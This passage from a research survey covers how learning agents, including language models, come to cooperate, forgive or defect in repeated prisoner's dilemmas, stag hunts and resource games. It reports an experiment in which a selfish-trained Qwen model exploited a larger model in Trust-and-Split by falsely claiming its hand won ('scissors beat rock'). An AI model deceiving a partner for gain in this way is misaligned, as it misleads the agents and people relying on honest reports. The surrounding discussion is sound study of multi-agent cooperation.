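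### Learners that remember the last round

Q-learners that remember the last round can learn win-stay lose-shift, a strategy that repairs mistakes. Bertrand and colleagues proved that a Q-learner playing a copy of itself can move from always-defect to win-stay lose-shift, even without exploration, if its starting values are suitably optimistic.

Take payoffs of T=3.8, R=3.6, P=2 and S=1.8 with a discount factor of 0.6. The values here are totals over all future rounds, so permanent mutual defection is worth 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5 and permanent cooperation is worth 9. The agent starts out defecting in every situation and goes through three stages:

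- Repeated mutual defection pulls the value of defecting after mutual defection down towards 5. The untried alternative, cooperating, has a starting value above 5, so the agent eventually switches to it.
- Both copies now cooperate after mutual defection but still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between the two. This is worth 6.5 when they are about to defect, and the value of defecting after mutual cooperation falls towards that figure.
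- If the starting value of cooperating after mutual cooperation is above 6.5, the agent switches to that as well. It is now playing win-stay lose-shift, and its value for continued cooperation moves towards 9.

The agent explores here because its value estimates are optimistic, so it tries each neglected move once the familiar one turns out worse than expected. The two copies also share one table of values, so they always change strategy together. Compte's separate learners could do so only if they happened to experiment in the same round.

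The proof requires the discount factor γ to be greater than (T − R)/(R − P). This is impossible in the 5/3/1/0 game, where defecting against win-stay lose-shift always earns more than cooperating. In the donation game, b must be greater than (1 + 1/γ)c, which is about 2.7c when γ is 0.6.

Exploration made this path less reliable. Bertrand and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 2,000 rounds for each pair of α and ε values, and cooperation was most likely when both were small. No run reached cooperation at ε = 0.2, which they attribute to win-stay lose-shift becoming unstable. In their paper, ε is the probability of making the less-preferred move, so 0.2 corresponds to 0.4 in the other studies.

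They found similar behaviour in deep Q-learning, where a neural network replaces the table of values. They trained the network against a random partner for 500 updates, then against itself while reducing exploration from entirely random play to a 1% chance of departing from the highest-valued move. The network went from always-defect to win-stay lose-shift, which it reached after about 6,000 updates.

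Training against a random partner teaches an agent to defect, since nothing it does affects what the partner does next. But it also produces optimistic values, because a random partner cooperates half the time. With the payoffs above, the agent would value cooperating at 7.05 and defecting at 7.25 in every situation, both well above the value of 5 for mutual defection. These values only approximate the conditions of the proof, but they let the agent discover that mutual defection is worse than it expected.

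Independently trained agents don't share a table, so in practice it matters more whether separate learners behave the same way. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) studied this case in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*. When an agent learns from individual rounds, its values fluctuate with its recent luck, and a higher learning rate makes the fluctuations larger. According to Wolfe and Plotkin, Barfuss and Meylahn found that these fluctuations increased overall cooperation among agents that remembered the last round. Bertrand and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that separate learners still cooperate most of the time. On average these learners mostly play win-stay lose-shift, but they move between several strategies, so cooperation is less stable than when an agent plays a copy of itself.

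Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, also simulated pairs that remembered the last round, with α and ε between 0.01 and 0.1. He counted a pair as cooperative only if its strategies restored cooperation after mutual defection and never let one player exploit the other repeatedly. To predict where this would happen, he calculated how strongly each game's payoffs would draw a population towards grim trigger and how strongly towards defection. The ratio of the first to the second at which cooperative strategies began to appear was proportional to ε for any given α and discount factor, so learners that explore more need a game that favours cooperation more.

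### Why the advice on exploration differs

| Study | Memory | Start | More exploration | Higher learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compte | None | Defection, with low values | Helps escape, shortens cooperation | Helps escape, shortens cooperation |
| Banchio and Mantegazza | None | Optimistic values | Ends cooperation above a limit | Not tested, since the theory assumes very small updates |
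| Bertrand and colleagues | Last round, one shared table | Defection, with optimistic values | Makes cooperation less likely | Makes cooperation less likely |
| Schaefer | Last round | Optimistic or pessimistic values | Requires a more favourable game | Changes how much exploration matters |

Most of the disagreement comes from the values agents start with. Agents with optimistic values will try cooperation without extra exploration, so adding more mainly disturbs them once they have found it. Agents that have already learned to expect little from cooperation have to rediscover it by experimenting. In Banchio and Mantegazza's theory they never do, because each update is so small that a chance run of joint experiments has no effect. Compte's agents could rediscover cooperation because one joint success could change their preferences.

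One compromise is to explore a lot early in training and less later, as Bertrand and colleagues' neural network did. This keeps exploratory moves from breaking up cooperation once agents have learned it, but it doesn't ensure that they learn it. Separate agents that are still defecting when exploration becomes rare are likely to keep defecting. Resetting their value estimates to optimistic ones might work better than adding random moves, but none of these studies tested that on a pair stuck in mutual defection.

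Starting values may also matter less in long runs. Schaefer found roughly the same boundary between cooperation and defection whether his agents had optimistic or pessimistic starting values. But in Bertrand and colleagues' examples without exploration, agents whose starting values broke any one of the conditions failed to reach win-stay lose-shift. Constant exploration might explain the difference by gradually erasing the influence of starting values, which may persist indefinitely in agents that never explore.

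### A population of gradient learners

Wolfe and Plotkin looked at another way of getting learners out of defection, by letting them learn at different speeds. They simulated 2,500 agents, each with its own p and q, in a donation game where b was twice c. They kept p and q between 0.001 and 0.999, which is equivalent to a small error rate. The agents started with random strategies. At every step, each agent played all the others and then updated its p and q.

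A population of agents that all had a learning rate of 0.2 ended at always-defect. Another population, whose rates were spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.39 with the same average, approached generous tit-for-tat.

Both populations first became less forgiving. Cooperation benefits an agent only if its partner's degree of reciprocity exceeds c/b, here 0.5, and only about one in eight random strategies is that reciprocal. Agents therefore lowered both p and q, and eventually every agent had a q of 0.001. Wolfe and Plotkin call this the transient unforgiving state.

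At that point, agents in both populations almost never cooperate, but not all of them are always-defectors. Two feuding agents with p = 0.9 and q = 0.001 cooperate in only about 1% of rounds, yet each would return the other's cooperation nine times out of ten. Two always-defectors cooperate in 0.1% of rounds and don't return each other's cooperation.

Wolfe and Plotkin confirmed that the outcome depends on how much reciprocity has survived by this stage. When the population with unequal learning rates entered the unforgiving state, they switched all its agents to the same, sufficiently low rate, and it still reached generous tit-for-tat. When they switched the population with equal rates to unequal ones, it still ended at always-defect.

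### Why slow learners stay reciprocal

Early on, an agent can raise its payoff by lowering p and q together. For an agent that starts near tit-for-tat, for example, the slope of the payoff is about −0.158 in both p and q. Its first update lowers p by about 0.06 with a learning rate of 0.39, but by less than 0.002 with a rate of 0.01.

By the time the slow agent has moved far, most of the fast agents have become defectors, which changes what it learns. Lowering p gains it almost nothing, because p matters only after a partner cooperates and defectors hardly ever do. Its forgiveness, q, matters after nearly every round. Against a population of always-defectors, q falls 999 times as fast as p, so a slow learner can lose all its forgiveness at this stage while its p falls by only about 0.001.

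When the agents have equal learning rates, they go through the early decline together, and none keeps a very high p. Their average p in the unforgiving state is higher than in the unequal population, but their maximum is lower. The unequal population has more complete defectors, but also some agents that are still strongly reciprocal.

A few strongly reciprocal agents can outweigh many defectors. When every q is at its minimum, a partner with reciprocity r₂ pushes the p of an agent with reciprocity r₁ up or down in proportion to

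(br₂ − c)(1 + r₂) / (1 − r₁r₂)².

The denominator becomes very small when both players are highly reciprocal, because each act of cooperation sets off a long series of reciprocated acts. When b is twice c, an agent with r = 0.9 is pushed upward by a partner like itself about 42 times as strongly as it is pushed downward by an always-defector. Reciprocal agents become more reciprocal even when they are heavily outnumbered, and in time their presence makes reciprocity worthwhile for the defectors too.

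Wolfe and Plotkin proved that if the average of (br − c)(1 + r) over the population is positive while every q stays at its minimum, all the agents move to tit-for-tat, whatever their learning rates. But agents surrounded by reciprocators soon gain by forgiving, so q doesn't stay at its minimum. The simulated population began to forgive before it met the condition, so the evidence for its recovery comes from the simulation rather than the proof.

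The agents did not begin leaving the unforgiving state until around step 4,500, and by step 5,800 all of them had the maximum p. Their average forgiveness was then 0.41, below the safe limit of about 0.5. Fast learners soon settled near the limit, while slow ones remained spread out above and below it.

Unequal learning rates also protected cooperation once it was established. Wolfe and Plotkin started populations of 250 agents at generous tit-for-tat and slightly shifted the strategies of a random share of them, running 500 trials for each type of population. Populations with unequal rates recovered in every trial, while those with equal rates never did. At equal rates, raising every agent's forgiveness by one millionth was enough to end cooperation.

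More variation in learning rates let populations cooperate at somewhat lower ratios of b to c, but at some ratios no amount of variation was enough. Results were mixed in groups of 10, while in groups of 1,000 the payoffs and the spread of learning rates almost completely determined the outcome. Slow learning also only preserves existing reciprocity, so differences in learning rate don't help if all the agents start as defectors. The agents in this model know exactly which change would improve their payoff against the whole population, whereas most learning agents have to estimate it from a sample of games.

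### Noise in the updates

Random changes to strategies can substitute for unequal learning rates. Wolfe and Plotkin added a small random amount to every agent's p and q at each update. This noise changes the strategy itself, whereas exploration changes only a single move. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.05, populations with equal learning rates also ended near generous tit-for-tat, though their strategies were more spread out at 0.05.

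Noise probably works by creating the reciprocal agents that slow learning would have preserved. In a population of defectors, learning at a rate of 0.2 lowers p by only 0.0001 per update. Noise of 0.01 is a hundred times larger, so p can drift upwards with almost no loss of payoff, and in a large population some agents will have a high p at any given time.

Isolated pairs, 98.9% of which ended up defecting, also had noise in their updates. Wolfe and Plotkin conclude that noise helps populations but not pairs. But the comparison isn't fair. The pairs had noise of only 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.02, and the reported result is from step 1,240. Over that many updates, noise of 0.001 would typically move p by about 0.035, compared with about 0.35 for noise of 0.01. The pairs therefore had little chance to drift back to reciprocity. A fair test would give them the same noise as the populations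 and much more time.

Pairs may also do worse because a defector in a pair needs its one partner to become reciprocal, whereas only some members of a large population need to. Wolfe and Plotkin cite work by McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2022) in which two gradient learners typically failed to reach full cooperation, but large populations whose members met in random pairs could reach it.

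## Rewarding agents for their partner's payoff

Exploration and learning rates affect how an agent searches for a better strategy, but they don't change the payoffs it learns from. A designer can also change those payoffs. With a prosocial weight w, the agent's training reward becomes

own payoff + w × partner's payoff.

Here w is the weight on the partner's payoff, not the chance of another round as in earlier formulas. A selfish agent has w = 0, and an agent with w = 1 learns from the sum of both payoffs.

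### How the weight lowers the threshold

The effect on a learner in the donation game follows from a short calculation, worked out here rather than taken from a published study. When the agent cooperates a little more, each extra act costs it c and gives its partner b, which adds wb to the agent's reward. A partner with reciprocity r responds with r extra acts of its own. Each of these brings the agent b and costs the partner c, so it is worth b − wc to the agent. Cooperating therefore raises the agent's reward when r(b − wc) is greater than c − wb, or

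r > (c − wb)/(b − wc).

At w = 0 this is the familiar threshold c/b. The next table shows how the threshold falls as w rises, with b = 2, c = 1 and errors in 5% of moves. The third column gives the most a player can forgive before a partner with that weight does better by defecting. The last two columns give payoffs per round, excluding the prosocial bonus, for players who forgive this maximum amount.

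| Weight w | Reciprocity needed | Most forgiveness | Each of two such players | Such a player against an always-defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 44% | 0.90 | −0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 53% | 0.91 | −0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 68% | 0.93 | −0.58 |
| 0.4 | 0.13 | 86% | 0.94 | −0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 100% | 0.95 | −0.85 |

Raising w from 0 to 0.25 allows more forgiveness, but using all of the extra forgiveness earns a pair only 0.03 more per round and increases the loss to an always-defector by 0.20. The lower threshold is more useful as a safety margin. At w = 0.25, tit-for-tat still makes cooperation worthwhile at error rates up to 36%, compared with 25% for selfish partners. The lower threshold also helps early in training, because about one in four random reactive strategies is reciprocal enough to make cooperation worthwhile for an agent with w = 0.25, twice as many as for a selfish agent.

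A player can forgive more when its partner has a higher weight w, but raising its own w doesn't change how much it can forgive. If A has w = 0.25 and B is selfish, B can forgive 68% of A's defections, while A can still forgive only 44% of B's. Training may still push A above that 44% limit, because A's reward rises with its own cooperation whenever B's reciprocity is above 0.29.

At w = c/b the threshold disappears, and the agent gains reward by cooperating with anyone, including an always-defector. When w is less than c/b, an always-defector's reciprocity of zero still falls short of the threshold, so the agent learns to stop cooperating with it. To soften retaliation without removing it, w should therefore lie between 0 and c/b.

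In the 5/3/1/0 game, adding the partner's payoff to an agent's reward with weight w also makes it easier to end a feud. Suppose an agent is taking turns defecting with a tit-for-tat partner and it is the agent's turn to retaliate. Cooperating earns more reward than continuing the feud if the chance of another round is above (2 − 3w)/(3 − 2w). This threshold is two in three for a selfish agent (w = 0), one in two at w = 0.25 and one in four at w = 0.5.

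But with these payoffs, unlike in the donation game, the weight w at which cooperating becomes the better choice depends on what the partner does. In a single round against a cooperator, defecting is worth 5 and cooperating is worth 3 + 3w, so cooperating is better only when w is above 2/3. Against a defector, defecting is worth 1 + w and cooperating is worth 5w, so cooperating is better once w is above 1/4. An agent that has a weight between these values and gives little importance to future rounds will learn to cooperate with defectors and defect against cooperators, the reverse of reciprocity.

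### Stag hunts, where one prosocial agent can be enough

The clearest evidence for prosocial rewards comes from a different game, the stag hunt, in which two players each choose whether to hunt a stag or forage. Hunting together gives the highest payoff, hunting alone gives the lowest, and foraging is safe. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, nobody gains by foraging when their partner hunts. Selfish learners often end up foraging anyway, because hunting is risky when the partner might forage.

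Peysakhovich and Lerer's *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) compares selfish agents with prosocial agents, which give both payoffs equal weight (w = 1). In the basic game, each agent gets 2 if both hunt, a forager gets 1, and the payoff for hunting alone varies. If a lone hunter gets −2, a selfish agent should hunt only if it is at least 75% sure that its partner will. A prosocial agent needs to be only 37.5% sure, because it also counts the harm to its partner if it forages while the partner hunts. In this game, equal weighting halves the required confidence whatever the payoff for hunting alone.

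They proved that the range of starting beliefs leading to joint hunting grows with either player's prosociality. If one player gives enough weight to the other's payoff, joint hunting becomes the only stable outcome, even if the other player is selfish. The weight needed can be higher than equal weighting (w = 1), which made joint hunting more likely in their simulations but didn't guarantee it. Making one agent in a pair prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial. The prosocial agent hunted reliably, so its selfish partner could learn that hunting was worthwhile, and the prosocial agent often ended up with a higher payoff as a result.

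A single prosocial agent had less influence in larger groups. With five agents in a star-shaped network, making the central one prosocial greatly improved the chance that everyone would hunt, but when all five were connected to each other, making one of them prosocial made little difference. In a "weak-link" game, where the lowest effort among five players determined the group's success, coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial.

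Results also varied when agents moved around a grid and learned from images. Making one agent prosocial helped in a game about waiting for plants to ripen, because random play often led to ripe plants, and agents learned that waiting brought higher rewards. It helped little in a game where the stag chased the nearest agent. During early random play, the agent being chased usually ran into the stag alone, so it learned to stay away before it had hunted successfully with its partner.

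Language-model agents have the same trouble coordinating. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), 90% of ordinary training runs on a repeated stag hunt ended with both agents choosing the safe option.

The stag-hunt result doesn't carry over directly to the prisoner's dilemma, where a selfish agent learns to defect against a partner who always cooperates, because defecting gives it a higher payoff. In the stag hunt, the best response to a partner who always hunts is to hunt too. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma.

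A repeated prisoner's dilemma resembles a stag hunt when players can choose only between tit-for-tat and always-defect. Over a long match, two tit-for-tat players do best, while a tit-for-tat player who meets a defector does slightly worse than another defector would. A modest weight on the partner's payoff could help agents settle on tit-for-tat. But learning agents can also choose to cooperate unconditionally, and a large weight rewards them for doing so.

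### Inequity aversion and the motive to punish

A designer can instead reward agents for having payoffs similar to their partner's. In the standard formula for inequity aversion, which comes from behavioural economics, an agent with one partner receives

own payoff − envy × (partner's lead) − guilt × (own lead),

where a lead counts as zero for whoever is behind. The envy and guilt weights set how much the agent loses by being behind or ahead.

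In a single round of the 5/3/1/0 game, a guilt weight above 0.4 makes cooperating the best reply to a cooperator, because exploiting one is then worth less than the 3 points from mutual cooperation. Defecting remains the best reply to a defector, so the game becomes a stag hunt. Envy makes being exploited worse, so an agent needs more confidence in its partner before it will cooperate. With guilt at 0.6 and no envy, an agent should cooperate if it expects its partner to do so with probability above 50%. Raising envy to 1 moves that threshold to 86%, so the agent abandons cooperation sooner when it begins to doubt its partner.

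*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) tested both motives in two games where five agents collect apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the field to clean a polluted water source. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, and an area stripped bare never recovers. In both games, an agent can fire a beam that fines another agent.

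| Game | Guilt | Envy |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Increased cooperation | Did not increase cooperation |
| Harvest | Small improvement when all five agents had it | Large improvement, even when only one agent in five had it |

Guilt worked directly, by making it less rewarding to get ahead of others, while envy worked by leading agents to fine those who took too much. Hughes and colleagues explain that a few fines can have a large effect because agents have to discover defection through exploration and carry it out badly at first. If other agents fine these early attempts, defection may never become rewarding enough to learn.

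The same envy could do harm in a retaliation spiral, because an accidental defection puts the partner behind by as much as a deliberate one and gives it as much reason to retaliate. Hughes and colleagues' agents compare running totals of payoffs, in which older payoffs gradually fade, so an agent can remain behind for several rounds.

Suppose each agent's total keeps 90% of its value from one round to the next, and A earns 5 by accidentally defecting against B. If B retaliates while A cooperates, B earns 5, but A's earlier 5 has faded to 4.5. B is now ahead, which gives A a reason to retaliate. Guilt gives B a reason to make amends, but Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of only 0.05.

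Their experiments show that envy can deter overuse of a shared resource, but they don't show that it is safe where accidents are common. The beam also lets an agent punish without taking too many apples. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can punish only by defecting, which its partner may take as a new offence.

### Measuring the partner's payoff

All these rewards depend on the partner's payoff, which an agent usually can't observe outside a simulation. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) had agents estimate it. Each agent learned to predict its own reward from what it saw and did, then applied the same model to what other agents saw and did. In Clean Up and in Escape Room, where some agents must take a penalty to pull a lever so that others can leave, the best of these agents matched agents that could see the true rewards. In Commons Harvest, where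 the estimates were weakest, agents that could see the true rewards produced more in total, though nearly all of the extra went to one agent.

The method assumes that both agents value the same things. If they don't, the agent estimates what it would have earned in its partner's place instead of its partner's actual payoff. Random errors in the estimates can also mislead envious agents. Even if two agents earn the same, each will sometimes estimate that it is behind.

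Mohamed and colleagues found that the settings with the highest total payoff often left one agent with almost nothing. In Escape Room, agents took turns doing the job that lowered their own payoff once each kept a record of its estimated payoffs across episodes and gave less weight to its own gains after it had been ahead.

Designers usually choose the size of a social reward by hand. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, instead estimated a guilt weight of 1.118 from changes in people's happiness after their choices hurt a partner. The standard error was 7.39, so the data fit a wide range of weights, including zero. They also tested the weight in a lottery game where the partner could not retaliate, so the estimate gives little guidance on choosing w for a repeated dilemma.

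### Gifts and shared payoffs

A self-interested developer may have no reason to adopt prosocial rewards. In two alternatives, each agent still maximises its own payoff, but payoffs can be transferred between agents.

In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021), agents chose a move and could also give their partner 10 points of their own reward. The table shows how often pairs of Q-learners with neural networks reached joint hunting in 1,024 runs of each stag hunt. The reward was 2 for joint hunting and 1 for foraging, as in Peysakhovich and Lerer's version.

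| Game | Payoff for hunting alone | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round, low risk | −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| One round, medium risk | −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| One round, high risk | −10 | 0% | 19.0% |
| Ten rounds, medium risk | −6 | 0% | 19.7% |

Gifts made early in training offset some of the risk of hunting alone. Agents later stopped giving, because in a single round an agent always earns more by keeping its points. Gifts slightly reduced success in the low-risk game, perhaps because having more actions to try made learning harder. Even with gifts, most runs ended in foraging.

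Wang and colleagues proved that gifts don't change the stable outcomes of any one-round game. In the stag hunt, gifts can make joint hunting easier to reach because it is already a stable outcome. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, the only stable outcome is mutual defection, so gifts can't make cooperation stable. They might in a repeated game, where a player could cooperate only if it receives a gift, but Wang and colleagues tested repeated play only in the stag hunt.

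A binding agreement to share payoffs can make cooperation the stable outcome. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) studied contracts in which each player keeps a fixed share of its payoff and gives the rest to the others. They calculated the largest share players can keep if cooperation is to be each player's best choice whatever the others do. In their prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns a player 1 point and cooperating gives its partner 3, so each player can keep just under three quarters of its payoff.

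This matches the point at which the threshold for prosocial agents vanishes. A player who keeps 3/4 of its own payoff and receives 1/4 of its partner's values the partner's points one third as much as its own, a weight of c/b. Players who are somewhat reciprocal can share less. By the threshold formula, a partner with r = 0.2 reduces the required weight from 1/3 to 1/7, so each player could keep 7/8 of its payoff.

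Unlike a prosocial reward, the contract compensates a player who cooperates with a defector and changes a selfish partner's incentives. Without the contract, the cooperator earns 0 and the defector 4. If both keep three quarters of their points, the cooperator receives 1 of the defector's 4 points, and the defector is left with 3, the same as it would have earned by cooperating. But a contract requires transferable payoffs and a means of enforcement, such as a court or a program that makes the transfer automatically.

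### Language models trained on their own or shared rewards

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, compared selfish and prosocial training in language models, along with a third method that rewards reciprocity. They used three two-player games, each lasting ten rounds:

- The iterated prisoner's dilemma has the usual 5/3/1/0 payoffs. The prompt called the moves A and B and did not name the game, so that models could not simply recall advice about it.
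- In Split No-Comm, players divide hats, books and balls. Both can see how much each item is worth to each player, either 1 or 10 points, and both submit a claim without talking. If they claim too much in total, the game divides the items in proportion to their claims.
- In Trust-and-Split, players divide ten coins after exchanging messages. Each has a private rock, paper or scissors hand, and coins are worth 10 points each to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Both do best over time if they tell the truth and let the winner take all the coins.

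In the selfish version, each model learned from its own reward while playing a copy of itself. Models from several families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma, all learned to play greedily in the three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they started out partly cooperative but stopped cooperating during training. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands but claimed all the coins.

For the prosocial version, Piche and colleagues used the same method but rewarded each model with the sum of both players' payoffs, which gives the partner's payoff a weight of 1. These models learned to cooperate almost perfectly with each other.

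The third method, Advantage Alignment, adds a term to the training update. An agent's advantage in a round measures how much better the game went for it from that point on than in comparable games. Ordinary training reinforces moves with a positive advantage. Advantage Alignment reinforces a move in round t according to

own advantage + βγ × (sum of own earlier advantages) × partner's advantage,

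where recent rounds count for more in the sum, β sets the strength of the added term, and γ is the discount factor. The added term works like a prosocial weight that changes during the game. If the agent has done well so far, the weight is positive and training reinforces moves that help the partner. If the agent has done badly, the weight is negative and training reinforces moves that hurt the partner. With the settings used for the prisoner's dilemma, a single earlier round with an advantage of +1 gives the partner's advantage a weight of about 0.4 in the next round, and one with an advantage of −1 gives it about −0.4.

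The table shows average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split for Qwen models with 7 billion parameters, over eight training runs.

| Agent's training | Partner's training | Agent's reward | Partner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed reward | Summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed reward | Own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
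| Advantage Alignment | Own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Summed-reward models did best with each other but badly against selfish models, earning less than two selfish models earned with each other. Advantage Alignment models lost little to selfish partners and took some advantage of unconditional cooperators. The pattern was similar in Split No-Comm, where two Advantage Alignment models earned 109.8 each and two greedy players earned 82.5. Against a greedy player, an Advantage Alignment model earned 82.0, while an unconditional cooperator earned 68.3.

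Piche and colleagues also trained new selfish models against partners that did not learn. After about 50 training steps in Trust-and-Split, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model running with low reasoning effort. The Qwen model sometimes claimed that it should get the coins because scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this. A selfish model trained against an Advantage Alignment partner learned to cooperate, because greedy play gave it a lower payoff.

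In the sample games Piche and colleagues show, Advantage Alignment models punish a greedy move and return to cooperation after their partner does. In the prisoner's dilemma sample, the model answers a defection with one defection, then cooperates again. Tit-for-tat behaves the same way, and two tit-for-tat players can't recover from an accidental defection. The researchers didn't introduce errors into the games, and ten rounds would give rare slips little time to cause long feuds. Their results are good evidence that the method teaches reciprocity, but don't show whether two such models would recover from a mistake.

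The added term can also reward mutual harm, because the product of the agent's earlier advantages and its partner's current advantage is positive when both are negative. Piche and colleagues found that if β was too large, agents could increase the term by doing badly themselves, so the researchers used the smallest value that reliably moved training away from greed.

Other parts of the training also mattered. The next table gives average rewards with one part removed at a time, from three runs of each version.

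| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without the added term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
| Without earlier versions as partners | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without comparing games with the same random events | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |

The added term was the only part of the method necessary in all three games. Even the full method was unreliable, since two of the eight runs ended in greedy play in both Split No-Comm and Trust-and-Split. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. The method also needs the partner's advantages, but only during training.

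### Whether selfish partners exploit prosocial agents

The results for summed rewards support the objection that prosocial agents are easy to exploit, but they test only a large weight on the partner's payoff. Summed rewards use a weight of 1, and in the 5/3/1/0 game any weight above 2/3 makes cooperating an agent's best move whatever its partner does. A smaller weight leaves the agent some protection against exploitation.

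In the donation game with b = 2, c = 1 and no errors, suppose a partner never cooperates after a defection and otherwise cooperates just often enough to keep a learning agent cooperating in every round. If the learner is selfish, the partner has to cooperate in half of the rounds, so the learner earns 0 a round and the partner earns 1.5. If the learner gives its partner's payoff a weight of w = 0.25, the partner can cooperate in only 29% of rounds, and the learner loses 0.43 a round while the partner earns 1.71. With w = 0.5, the partner doesn't have to cooperate at all, and the learner loses 1 a round. A moderate weight prevents an always-defector from exploiting the agent indefinitely, but it makes the agent more vulnerable to a partner that reciprocates as little as possible.

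The objection matters less if one developer controls both agents, since payoffs lost by one go to the other and cooperation raises the total. It matters more when developers train their agents separately. Piche and colleagues' averages for Trust-and-Split can be read as payoffs in a game where each developer chooses between own-reward and summed-reward training. This game is a prisoner's dilemma, because own-reward training earns a developer more whether the other uses own-reward training (27.5 instead of 17.5) or summed-reward training (50.6 instead of 49.9).

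For two developers, choosing between own-reward training and Advantage Alignment is a stag hunt. A developer's model earns more with Advantage Alignment if the other developer also uses it (41.6 instead of 30.0) and slightly less if the other doesn't (26.2 instead of 27.5). On these averages, Advantage Alignment is the better choice if more than about one in ten partners use it too. This estimate is rough because rewards between two Advantage Alignment models varied widely across training runs.

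## Training against varied partners

Most of the learning agents described so far trained against copies of themselves or others learning the same way. If all these partners come to defect, an agent never needs to tell a hostile partner from a cooperative one. Piche and colleagues varied the partners a little by keeping earlier versions of their models in the pool, which proved essential in one of their three games. Other researchers have gone further, giving partners different motives or strategies, or letting agents choose whom to play.

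### Which partners reward reciprocity

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, gives the example of an agent that meets always-defectors in half of its games and tit-for-tat players in the other half. It will learn to follow its partner's lead. The table shows the agent's average total payoff against three pools of partners over ten rounds of the 5/3/1/0 game without errors.

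| Agent's strategy | Only always-defectors | Half always-defectors, half always-cooperators | Half always-defectors, half tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 10 | 30 | 12 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 19.5 | 19.5 |

Reciprocity is the best of the three strategies only in the last column. Adding unconditional cooperators makes the pool more varied, but defecting also earns the most against them, so the agent gains nothing by finding out which kind of partner it has. It does gain from telling tit-for-tat players apart from always-defectors, because the best response to each is different.

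A pool that teaches forgiveness also needs partners that sometimes defect by accident. Suppose the tit-for-tat players in the last column did this. A defection after several rounds of mutual cooperation would almost certainly be an accident, because an always-defector would have defected from the start. The agent would earn more by forgiving it. A defection in round 1 would more likely come from an always-defector, and forgiving it would usually be a waste.

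### Mixed social preferences

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave learning agents such preferences as angles. An agent at 0° wants all the reward for itself, one at 45° wants an equal split, and one at 90° wants everything to go to the others. Its training reward is its own payoff minus a penalty for the gap between its preferred angle and the angle of the actual split. Unlike a prosocial weight, which always favours giving the partner more, this penalty also applies when others get more than the agent's target.

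McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, which played in random groups of five. The two games were Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches and a patch never recovers once agents have eaten all its apples. In uniform populations, all agents had the same angle. In mixed populations, the angles varied around a mean with a standard deviation of about 6° to 11°. The table shows the group's total payoff at the end of training, followed by an equality score from 0 (one agent gets everything) to 1 (all get the same).

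| Population | Mean angle | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 588, 0.90 | −10, 0.16 |
| Uniform | 45° | 666, 0.97 | 1, 0.54 |
| Uniform | 90° | 1,553, 0.29 | 564, 0.41 |
| Mixed | 45° | 764, 0.95 | 6, 0.38 |
| Mixed | 60° | 861, 0.91 | 319, 0.64 |
| Mixed | 75° | 1,168, 0.76 | 1,939, 0.87 |

Uniform populations at 90° earned high totals, but a few agents collected most of the reward while the rest worked for them. McKee and colleagues therefore also compared the median agent's payoff. In HarvestPatch, it was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, it was 14.4 in mixed populations and 4.2 in uniform ones.

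It isn't clear that variety caused the difference. The mixed and uniform populations had only one mean angle in common, 45°, and they did about equally well there. The best results came from mixed populations at 75°, but McKee and colleagues trained no uniform population at that angle. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of angles helped slightly in HarvestPatch when the mean was high and had no significant effect in Cleanup.

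The study also provides little evidence about forgiveness. Agents could give up 1 point to fine another agent 50, and the selfish populations did this often at first but soon learned to stop retaliating altogether, so they had no need to learn how to end a feud. McKee and colleagues measured payoffs at the end of training, but did not test how agents responded to a single accidental defection or introduce partners from outside the population.

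Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) tested unfamiliar partners in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They trained four agents with social value orientation angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° on two-player games in which players gather cooperative or defecting resources before they interact. They then froze these four and trained a new, selfish agent against them. In a stag hunt, the new agent learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, but in the prisoner's dilemma it learned to defect against everyone.

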